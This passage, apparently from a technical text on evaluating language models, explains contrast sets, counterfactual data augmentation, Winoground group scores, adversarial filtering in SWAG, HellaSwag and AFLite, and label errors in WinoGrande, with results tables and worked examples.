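$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

Getting every item in a set right is much harder than getting most items right. If a model is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent, it passes a set of four with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. But errors are rarely independent, and the same 90% accuracy would give a pass rate of 90% if the errors filled whole sets, or only 60% if each error fell in a different set.

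On pairs with opposite answers, a model that ignores the edit gets 50% of the items right but passes none of the pairs. A model that guesses between two labels also gets 50% of the items right, but it passes 25% of the pairs. Consistency therefore distinguishes these two kinds of failure, while accuracy does not. Larger sets are harder to pass, so consistency scores are not directly comparable between datasets whose sets differ in size.

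### What the edits revealed

Gardner and colleagues tested models that were at or near the best of their time. The table shows seven of the ten datasets. In the consistency column, a set counts as passed only if the model also got the original item right.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
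| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Count, sort or calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Decide whether a sentence is true of two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Decide which word a prepositional phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

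The first two score columns give the percentage of correct answers, except for DROP, where the measure (F1) gives partial credit. Scores fell most on DROP, by about 25 points. Some of its edits added reasoning steps, which made the questions harder for reasons unrelated to surface cues. But the model scored 67.5 on those edits and only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events, so the extra steps can't explain most of the decline.

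The clearest failure was in UD English. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The scores imply that the parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, got exactly one of the two versions right in about 76% of the pairs. It seems to have mostly relied on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard parsing test, where such cases are too rare to affect the result much.

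BoolQ shows the opposite pattern, with the model's errors concentrated in a minority of the passages. Its 70 sets contain 339 edited items, or almost five each. If errors had been independent and the sets equal in size, the model would have passed about 17% of the sets, but it passed 59%.

The edited items might be harder or less clear than the originals. To check this, Gardner and colleagues took four of the datasets and answered items they had not written themselves. Their scores were between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. The model's score fell by 15.1 points on the dataset where theirs fell by 6.8.

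Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items would take 17 to 50 hours, or about a week of work for one person. Parsing items took about 15 minutes each because the editors also had to annotate the grammar. The models in the table date from 2020 or earlier, and general language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are mainly evidence about what the original tests missed.

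Contrast sets and adversarial examples are easy to confuse because both use small changes to an input to expose errors. A contrast set mostly exposes a model that keeps its answer when the correct answer changes, whereas an adversarial example exposes a model that changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same. A model that gave the same answer to every input would fail every contrast set whose correct answers differ, but no adversarial example could change its answer.

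### Training on edited items

If edited examples reveal that a model relies on surface cues, training on such examples might teach it not to. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this with film reviews and SNLI in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Their counterfactually augmented data combined ordinary training items with versions that crowdworkers had edited to fit a different label. The crowdworkers had to keep each text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

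For SNLI, some workers edited only the hypothesis and others edited only the premise. For example, one worker kept the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool" but changed the premise from a woman cutting something with scissors to a woman reading something about scissors, which changed the label from entailment to contradiction.

Editing the premise gives each hypothesis a different label from its original one, so cues in the hypothesis point to the wrong answer. A network that saw only hypotheses scored 69.0% on SNLI but 15.4% on the items with edited premises, below the 34.6% for always choosing the most frequent label.

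Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on both sentences:

| Training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With equal amounts of data, the edited pairs raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on SNLI by about four. But this improvement could come from learning how crowdworkers edit sentences, just as BERT learned the templates in HANS. Data from other sources is a better test. After training on original and edited film reviews, BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. Its accuracy also rose by about four points on both tweets and Yelp reviews.

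The method did not help for NLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the SNLI edits and tested it on MNLI. It did no better than when trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. It did worse on items that add "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The edited data was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data.

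Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, a premise might describe a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. If a worker changes "eating" in the hypothesis to "drinking", the rest of the hypothesis appears once with entailment and once with contradiction. This helps the model ignore surface cues, as it should, but it also makes the number of children look irrelevant, even though changing "two" to "three" would also change the label.

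Joshi and He worked this out for a simple linear model whose features are either genuine (they determine the label in general) or spurious (they predict it only in the training data). Editing all the genuine features teaches the model to ignore the spurious ones. If the edits change only some of the genuine features, the model learns to ignore the rest as well. Let $\mu_r$ be the vector of average values of all the genuine features for the positive label, scaled to length 1, and let $\mu_{r1}$ be the part that the edits change. With the other quantities in the model also set to 1, training on the edits gives a larger error than using no edits at all if

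$$\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767$$

They then trained RoBERTa on small sets of SNLI pairs with one type of edit each and tested it on several types:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation | Quantifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.16% | 74.94% | 69.25% | 74.36% |
| Replaced words | 79.70% | 68.61% | 66.00% | 69.90% |
| Inserted words | 67.83% | 79.30% | 55.00% | 66.31% |

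Training on one type of edit helped with items of that type and hurt on the others, much as training ESIM on swapped nouns did not prepare it for moved adjectives. Training on replacements of whole phrases, a broader type of edit, carried over better. Accuracy on MNLI also rose when the training data included more types of edit but stayed the same size. The method seems to need edits that are much more varied than those crowdworkers usually produce.

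### Winoground

Scoring by groups is also useful when the items in a group have to be matched with one another. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test models that judge how well a caption fits an image. Each of the 400 examples has two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption is "the tree is in the shopping cart", and the other swaps the tree and the cart. Four experts wrote the captions and chose the images.

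A model gives a score $s(C, I)$ to each of the four combinations of caption and image. If $C_0$ belongs with $I_0$ and $C_1$ with $I_1$, there are three measures of success:

- **Text score:** The model prefers the right caption for each image, so $s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0)$ and $s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1)$.
- **Image score:** The model prefers the right image for each caption, so $s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_0, I_1)$ and $s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_1, I_0)$.
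- **Group score:** All four inequalities hold.

With random scores, the chance of passing each of the first two measures is 1/4, because two independent comparisons must both come out right. The group score requires both correct combinations to score higher than both wrong ones. Any two of the four combinations could score highest, which gives six possible pairs. Only one pair is right, so chance is 1/6, or 16.67%. A model that ignored word order would give both captions the same score and fail every time, since a tie counts as an error.

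| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| VinVL | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.50% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |
| Chance | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |

VinVL had the highest group score of the models tested, but it was still below chance. Some of the difficulty has little to do with composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning about the image and text, and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical captions.

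### Does the group score understate models?

A model that understood nothing should score at chance, so scores below chance suggest some systematic preference. The following made-up scores show how this can happen:

| | "The tree is in the shopping cart" | "The shopping cart is in the tree" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a tree in a cart | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Photo of a cart in a tree | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The model picks the right caption for each photo. But it scores the lower photo higher with both captions, so it picks the wrong photo for the first caption and fails the group.

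Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score is therefore too strict. They propose a group matching score, which compares the two possible ways of pairing all the captions and images:

$$s(C_0, I_0) + s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1) + s(C_1, I_0)$$

The example passes group matching, since 0.30 + 0.34 is more than 0.33 + 0.27. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16, a small model similar to CLIP, scored 10.25% by the group score and 67% by group matching. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 69.75% by the group score and 91.38% by group matching.

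Part of the increase arises because group matching is an easier test, which random scores pass half the time. One can correct for this by calculating how much of the distance from chance to 100% a score covers. By that measure, GPT-4.1 covers 64% with the group score and 83% with group matching. SigLIP-B16 is below chance with the group score and covers 34% with group matching. Both models still look better under group matching after the correction, but SigLIP-B16 still looks weak.

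Group matching can also pass a model that picks the wrong caption for one photo. If the lower photo's scores were 0.34 and 0.33, the model would score the same caption higher for both photos. The correct pairing would still have the higher total, because the gap between the other photo's scores is larger.

Zhu and colleagues describe the GPT-4.1 result as the first to surpass human performance, but the human figure of 85.5% is a group score. They point out that a model that matches captions to images correctly can then get a correct group score by training on the pairing it chose. This training relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one image. The people in the Winoground study judged one caption and one image at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected them to do substantially better if they could see both captions and both images together.

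Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, separate the two sources of failure more directly. CLIP represents each image and caption as a vector, and the score depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Anudeep and Poddar remove from each image vector the part that points towards the average of the two captions. The two captions' scores for that image then become equal and opposite, with the preferred caption positive:

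$$s'(C_0, I) = -s'(C_1, I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s(C_0, I) - s(C_1, I)\bigr)$$

The ranking of the captions for each image doesn't change. But if the model ranks the right caption first for both images, both correct pairs now have positive scores and both wrong pairs have negative scores, so the model passes the whole group. The new group score therefore equals the old text score.

This raised CLIP's group score from 9% to 31%, and five CLIP and SigLIP models gained between 21 and 27 points. About 60% of the failures on the image score already met the group matching condition, so the low group scores were partly due to models scoring one image higher regardless of the caption. But chance for the text score is 25%, so at 31% CLIP is only slightly better than chance at choosing captions.

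### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

When a model's answer changes after an edit, this doesn't necessarily show that the model responded to the edit's meaning, because a paraphrase can change the answer too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the gender edits provide no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

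Any edit changes the wording as well as the meaning. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, since longer paraphrases change more answers. If $p$ is the original prompt, $p'$ the targeted edit and $p''$ the paraphrase, the quantity to test is

$$\Delta = d(p, p') - d(p, p'')$$

where $d$ measures how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers differ between two prompts. The targeted edit has an effect of its own only if $\Delta$ is above zero on average.

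They applied this to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama 3.1 models. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase did, and all five involved adding colourful language to the smaller model's prompts. The method does detect strong effects. When the models were asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But the comparison may have missed small effects in the earlier study, because it had only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly.

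Contrast sets have a version of the same problem. Their edits have known correct answers, so a model that fails to change its answer when it should has made an error. But on a yes-or-no task, a model that changed its answer after any edit would pass every pair whose original it got right. Adding a paraphrase with an unchanged answer to each set would catch such a model. The back-translated sentences in PAWS and the entailed items in HANS provide a similar check across each dataset as a whole.

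### CxMP

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses minimal pairs to test meanings that come from a grammatical construction. For instance, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder, although no single word means this. The benchmark's roughly 43,000 pairs cover nine constructions. Each pair gives the same sentence a plausible and an implausible continuation, and a model succeeds if it assigns the plausible version a higher average log-probability per token.

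To detect shortcuts, Oba and Sugawara swap the names in the sentence and ask about both roles:

| Sentence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. | Who provided it? | Gianna |
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. | Who received it? | Nancy |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. | Who provided it? | Nancy |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt. | Who received it? | Gianna |

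A model that always chose Gianna, or always chose the first name, would get two of the four right. It would score 50% on average accuracy, which CxMP reports, but zero on contrast consistency. Oba and Sugawara measure these biases separately by comparing scores across versions. In the OLMo 2 models, the biases were small early in training, when the answers were close to random. They grew as the models adopted shortcuts, then shrank as the models became more accurate.

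Small models trained on amounts of text closer to what a child hears scored near chance, and open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some constructions. GPT-5 got most of them right, but a GPT-5 model had also written the sentences, and the builders kept only pairs that a language model judged to be consistent in meaning. If GPT-5 was also the model that judged the pairs, the filter would have removed many of the items it was likely to get wrong. The items are mostly sound, since the majority answer of three native speakers was correct for 96.65% of a sample. The exception was sentences like "she kicked at the ball", which leave open whether she hit it, where the majority answer was correct only 67.86% of the time.

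Oba and Sugawara also replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones, keeping endings such as "-ed". Llama 3.1 70B did much worse on these sentences, though still slightly better than chance. With real words, it had apparently relied heavily on what the words usually mean together. But the invented words are rare strings of letters, so some of the drop may come from their unfamiliarity.

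## Filtering existing data

Large datasets such as SNLI already contain some natural sentence pairs that a model can't label correctly from the words alone, so researchers don't always have to write new items to test composition. To filter for these pairs, they run a classifier over the data and keep the items it gets wrong. Whether those items require composition depends on what information the classifier had.

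### Items with misleading words

Nie and colleagues proposed a filter in 2018 based on a classifier that uses the words in each sentence but not their structure. Each feature records whether a particular word occurs in the premise, a particular word occurs in the hypothesis, or a particular pair of words occurs with one in each. The classifier uses only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. From the word pairs it can learn, for instance, that "standing" in one sentence and "sitting" in the other usually means contradiction.

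If $v$ is the list of features for an item $x$, and $w_c$ holds the weights that the classifier has learned for the label $c$, it gives that label the probability

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot v)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot v)}$$

The lexically misleading score of an item is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any wrong label. With $c^*$ for the correct label, this is

$$f_{\text{LMS}}(x, c^*) = \max_{c \neq c^*} p(c \mid x)$$

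The filter keeps every item whose score is at least some threshold $\lambda$.

Nie and colleagues kept only the classifier's confident errors. If the classifier gets an item wrong because it saw too little of the words in training, it will probably not be confident in any label. A confident error suggests that it had seen the words often enough and that they pointed to the wrong answer. A higher threshold makes this more certain but leaves fewer items. On SNLI's development data, 999 items reach a score of 0.7, and only 148 reach 0.95.

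One of the 999 items describes the same state as "not standing" in one sentence and "sitting" in the other. The word "not" and the pair "standing"/"sitting" both suggest a contradiction. Suppose the correct label is entailment and the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.80 to contradiction, 0.15 to entailment and 0.05 to neutral. The score is then 0.80, so the item passes a threshold of 0.7.

The score can also identify items that only appear to require composition. A reader has to combine two negations to see that "We can't not go to sleep" entails "We have to go to sleep", but the pair's score is only 0.2376. Neither wrong label has a higher probability than that, so the classifier must have given the correct label at least 52% without any access to structure.

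The table shows accuracy on all of SNLI's development data and on two filtered subsets. It includes the two versions of ESIM that Nie and colleagues had modified to remove word-order information.

| | All items | Score of at least 0.5 | Score of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.17% | 62.76% | 55.28% |
| ESIM with a syntax tree | 88.10% | 64.60% | 57.51% |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.79% | 58.41% | 45.49% |
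| ESIM without recurrent layers | 82.37% | 48.64% | 40.49% |
| Most frequent label | 33.82% | 42.13% | 43.27% |
| People | 88.32% | 81.87% | 80.76% |

Shuffling the words in the training sentences lowered ESIM's score by 1.4 points on the full data but by almost 10 points on the strictest subset. Filtering therefore makes it easy to see a difference between models that is barely visible on the ordinary test set. On the strictest subset, the two versions without word order scored close to the rate for always choosing the most frequent label. The normal ESIM scored 12 points above that rate, so it did use structure to some extent.

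The version with a syntax tree is the same network as ESIM, except that it combines words according to a grammatical analysis. It beat ESIM by 2.2 points on the strictest subset, a difference of about 22 items that could be chance. But it was also slightly ahead on both filtered MNLI sets, despite being slightly behind on the full ones.

These percentages are harder to interpret than scores on balanced same-word pairs, where the words favour neither answer. The words in the filtered subsets favour the wrong answer, so a model loses points even if it uses them only for a first guess, which is sensible for ordinary text. The filter also selects mislabelled items, because a classifier that gets one right appears confidently wrong. The human figure, which compares a single annotator's label with the official one, is almost 8 points lower on the strictest subset than on the full data, though only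 2 points lower on MNLI's familiar genres. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets are small and noisy, and recommend them for analysing models, not for ranking them.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

The lexically misleading score targets one known weakness, reliance on words. Adversarial filtering instead removes examples that a chosen model, the adversary, can easily predict, without anyone having to specify which cues it uses.

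Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG* and used it to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question has a caption, the beginning of the next caption and four possible endings. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

The right ending comes from the real caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 candidates per question, and the filter chose among them by repeating three steps:

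1. It splits the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. It trains the adversary on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, it looks for wrong endings that the adversary rates below the real one. It replaces up to two of these per question with candidates that the adversary rates higher.

The adversary combined four simple models, including a bag-of-words model and one that used only the lengths of the texts and the probabilities a language model assigned to them. The adversary's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then checked the questions and discarded endings that were gibberish or as good as the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the best models of the time less than 60%.

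BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested it on damaged versions of the dataset. BERT scored 74.8% when given only the endings. When the context was included but the words in each ending were shuffled, its score fell by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions. BERT had mainly learned to recognise the style of machine-written endings. The filter had removed the stylistic differences that four simple models could detect, but BERT could detect others.

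A stronger adversary alone would not have fixed this. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the old endings again with BERT as the adversary, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because even the best of the 1,023 candidates were too unlike human writing. Its accuracy fell below 30% when OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the endings.

HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to select them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and the how-to website WikiHow. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, while guessing would give 25%. BERT-Large scored 63% on a variant that used the smaller BERT-Base to select the wrong endings and skipped the final human checks, so the difficulty depended partly on which model did the filtering. After training on SWAG, BERT-Large scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, although the two datasets pose the same kind of question.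 Zellers and colleagues expected models to eventually solve HellaSwag too, and proposed that researchers then build a new version against the best models of the day.

### How AFLite works

SWAG and HellaSwag depend on a large supply of machine-written wrong answers, and the adversary has to be trained again in every round. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, avoids both. It only deletes items, so researchers can apply it to any labelled dataset. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later analysed it and applied it to SNLI. The settings in brackets are the ones for SNLI:

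1. Train a language model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data (10%) and set that part aside. Use the trained model to turn every other item into a vector. These vectors never change afterwards.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part of fixed size (50,000 items) and a held-out part.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the vectors in the training part. Record its prediction for every held-out item.
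4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits (64 in total).
5. Give each item $i$ a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}$$

6. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a maximum number per round (10,000), but only those that score at least a threshold $\tau$ (0.75).
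7. Return to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer items than the maximum reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

A linear classifier is quick to train, so 64 of them per round cost little. The expensive language model runs only once.

Ideally, the filter would find the subset $S$, of at least $n$ items, on which such classifiers do worst. If $T$ is a random held-out part of $S$, and $\text{acc}_T$ is the accuracy on $T$ of a classifier trained on the rest of $S$, the goal is

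$$\min_{|S| \ge n} \ \mathbb{E}_T\left[\text{acc}_T\right]$$

A large dataset has too many subsets to search them all. But Le Bras and colleagues show that, when every held-out part has the same size, the expected accuracy equals the average predictability score of the items in $S$. Deleting the highest-scoring items is therefore a reasonable approximation, but it isn't exact because each deletion changes the scores of the remaining items.

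A toy example with eight NLI items shows this. Each item's vector is a single number recording whether the hypothesis contains a negation. For simplicity, each split holds out one item. The classifier predicts the more common label among the training items with the same number, and guesses if there is a tie. The filter may delete two items per round, and the threshold is 0.75.

| Items | Negation | Label | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
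|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Contradiction | 1 | Deleted |
| B, C | Yes | Contradiction | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | Yes | Entailment | 0 | 0 |
| E | No | Entailment | 1 | Deleted |
| F, G | No | Entailment | 1 | 0.5 |
| H | No | Contradiction | 0 | 0 |

When the filter holds out A in the first round, the other items with a negation are B, C and D. Two of these three are contradictions, so the classifier correctly predicts "contradiction". When the filter holds out D, the classifier again predicts "contradiction", which is wrong. Six items score 1, and the filter deletes two of them, here A and E. In the second round, holding out B leaves C and D, which have different labels, so the classifier guesses. No item now reaches 0.75, so the filter stops.

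The rule that a negation means contradiction was right for six of the eight original items (75%) and is right for four of the six that remain (67%), so the filter weakened the cue but did not eliminate it. AFLite could not have deleted items D and H. They may be valuable counterexamples to the rule, or an annotator may have labelled them wrongly, and AFLite treats both cases alike.

### WinoGrande

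Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite because the original Winograd schemas were few and language models had begun to solve them. Crowdworkers wrote about 38,000 new pairs of sentences with a blank in place of the pronoun. The sentences in each pair differ by a word or phrase that changes the answer. Other workers approved 53,000 of the 77,000 sentences, rejecting those that were ambiguous or that a reader could answer from the few words around the blank. The researchers used 6,000 of the approved sentences to train the RoBERTa model that produces the vectors. AFLite kept 12,282 of the other 47,000, including the 1,267 development items and 1,767 test items on which researchers now compare models.

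To measure AFLite's effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the vectors of items whose answer was the first option with those of items whose answer was the second. AFLite reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups along the main direction of variation from 2.53 to 0.12, where zero means identical distributions. Deleting items at random left it at 2.51. A filter based on pointwise mutual information between words and answers lowered it only to 2.42, so most of the pattern that AFLite removed did not consist of single words that gave away the answer.

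The pattern often involved positive and negative feelings. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can match "exciting" with the balls the monkey loves and "dull" with the blocks it ignores. In a pair that AFLite kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more time in the other.

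Filtering also left WinoGrande with less of the protection that Winograd schemas had. AFLite sometimes deleted one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and about a third of the remaining sentences have no partner. A rule that ignores the changed word is not guaranteed to fail on half of these sentences, as it is on complete pairs.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test set and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa's score depended on training with nearly 41,000 sentences, most of which AFLite had filtered out. When trained on only the 9,248 training sentences that AFLite kept, it did no better than chance. It also scored 50.0% when given only the words around the blank, so associations between nearby words were not enough to answer the questions.

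### SNLI after filtering

On SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and the evaluation data. To check whether lower scores were simply due to less training data, they also trained the models on a random subset of the same size:

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
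| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa lost 30 points, and the smaller training set explains about four of them. It scored above individual annotators on the full data but 15 points below them on the filtered data. Filtering in repeated rounds contributed to the drop, since deleting the most predictable items all at once, with a single model, lowered RoBERTa's score only to 72.1%.

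The hypothesis-only score of 48.5% is hard to judge. It is well above a third, but the filter left many more neutral items than contradictions, so always choosing the most frequent label may also score well above a third.

If filtering removes cues, a model trained on the remaining items should do better on tests where those cues mislead. Le Bras and colleagues tested this on the non-entailed items of HANS, which punish models that rely on word overlap. For this experiment they kept a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs. The table gives averages over five training runs of RoBERTa:

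| Training data | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI (550,000 pairs) | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random subset (182,000) | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered subset (182,000) | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered pairs were much more useful than the same number of random pairs, and even more useful than the full dataset. The constituent scores had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs, but the advantage over the random subset was large for all three shortcuts.

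It is less clear why the model improved. The filtered data has a larger share of neutral items, which could simply have made the model less inclined to answer "entailment". That would lower its accuracy on the entailed items of HANS, but Le Bras and colleagues did not report accuracy on those items. On a separate set of handwritten items about who did what to whom, the model scored 69.9% after training on the filtered data, slightly below the 72.6% it scored after training on the full data. So the filtered data made the model less dependent on overlap, but there is no sign that it improved the model's grasp of semantic roles.

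### The choice of adversary

AFLite's results depend on which adversary supplies the vectors. With vectors from ESIM, the filtered version of SNLI was much easier for RoBERTa, which scored 78.9% on it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the evaluation data of four datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, with 18 different adversaries, then tested 18 models trained on unfiltered data on each filtered set.

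Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets for nearly all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of the pretrained model DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, so the choice of adversary could affect which model appeared better. Some of this instability is to be expected, because all the models scored between about 35% and 45% after the strictest filtering of SNLI and MNLI, and a few items can change the ranking when scores are that close.

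Models did badly on test sets filtered by an adversary that came from the same pretrained model, and chance does not explain this. The tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, because the filter had selected examples that exploited its particular weaknesses. HellaSwag's original scores have a similar problem, since BERT-Large was both the adversary and one of the tested models. It still scored highest, so its lead over the other models may have been understated.

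Phang and colleagues used the five annotators' labels in SNLI and MNLI to check what kind of items AFLite kept. Agreement was high on the items it deleted in its first round, whichever adversary it used. Agreement was lower on the items it kept, and fell further as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Filtering can turn mislabelled items into a serious problem even if they are rare at first. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 items have the wrong label. If a filter keeps all 300, because a good model's correct answers don't match the labels, and keeps a tenth of the other 9,700, errors make up 300 of the remaining 1,270 items, or 24%. A model that labelled every item correctly would score 76%. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for contested items and testing whether a model can predict how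 opinions are divided, instead of counting one answer as correct.

### Why a hard item may not require composition

The filtered SNLI items that Le Bras and colleagues give as examples are difficult in several ways. AFLite kept a pair in which "People are throwing tomatoes at each other" entails that they are having a food fight. A model needs to know what a food fight is, but it hardly needs to work out how the words combine. AFLite also kept a pair with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech. The official label is "neutral", but many readers would choose "entailment". Matching the official label may depend more on guessing the annotators' habits than on understanding either sentence.

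AFLite also deletes items that do require composition. In the monkey example, a model has to know that the monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks. If "balls" and "blocks" swap places, the answer changes although the words stay the same. RoBERTa's vectors made the item easy, perhaps because they represented which verb went with which noun.

AFLite differs from the filter with the lexically misleading score mainly in the model it uses. The classifier of Nie and colleagues has no information about structure, so an item that it confidently gets wrong is at least a candidate for requiring composition. AFLite's adversary is a pretrained model that can use structure. The better it is at using structure, the more items it solves by composition. The filter deletes these along with the items it solves by shortcuts, so a perfect adversary would leave only items whose labels are wrong.

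Researchers can also use the adversary while people are still writing the items. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI, 2020), crowdworkers had an incentive to write NLI items that a model would label incorrectly, and they learned immediately whether each item had succeeded. The adversary was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, and each new adversary had also trained on the items from earlier rounds.

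Phang and colleagues took models trained only on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. About half did no better than chance on the first round, and nearly all did no better than chance on the other two. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the two rounds that people had written against it, so this method also seems to penalise the model used as the adversary. Phang and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because few such datasets exist. People writing examples can invent kinds of difficulty that no existing dataset contains, but they look for anything that makes the model fail, which may be arithmetic, a rare fact or an ambiguous phrase as easily as sentence structure.

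### WinoGrande and HellaSwag in 2025 and 2026

The models current when these datasets appeared are long obsolete. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) cites a WinoGrande score of 87.5% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, compared with 94% for people. Leading models have improved greatly since then, but their developers seldom seem to publish WinoGrande scores, and faulty items may account for much of the remaining room for improvement.

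While translating the WinoGrande test set by hand, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, found that 89 of its 1,767 items (5%) are either ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. A model that answered all the other items and half of these correctly would score about 97.5%. Ojastu and colleagues repaired the faulty items in their translation, but one annotator still marked 22 of the translated items as undecidable and another marked 106, with only eight in common. Gevers and colleagues removed 82 of the 1,267 development items because of bad grammar, answers that could be guessed from simple word statistics, and other faults.

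Gevers and colleagues then rewrote the other development sentences so that the blank came at the end. Every model they tested scored lower on the new versions. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68%. They found that memorised test items had little effect on the original scores, and concluded that WinoGrande overestimates the models' reasoning.

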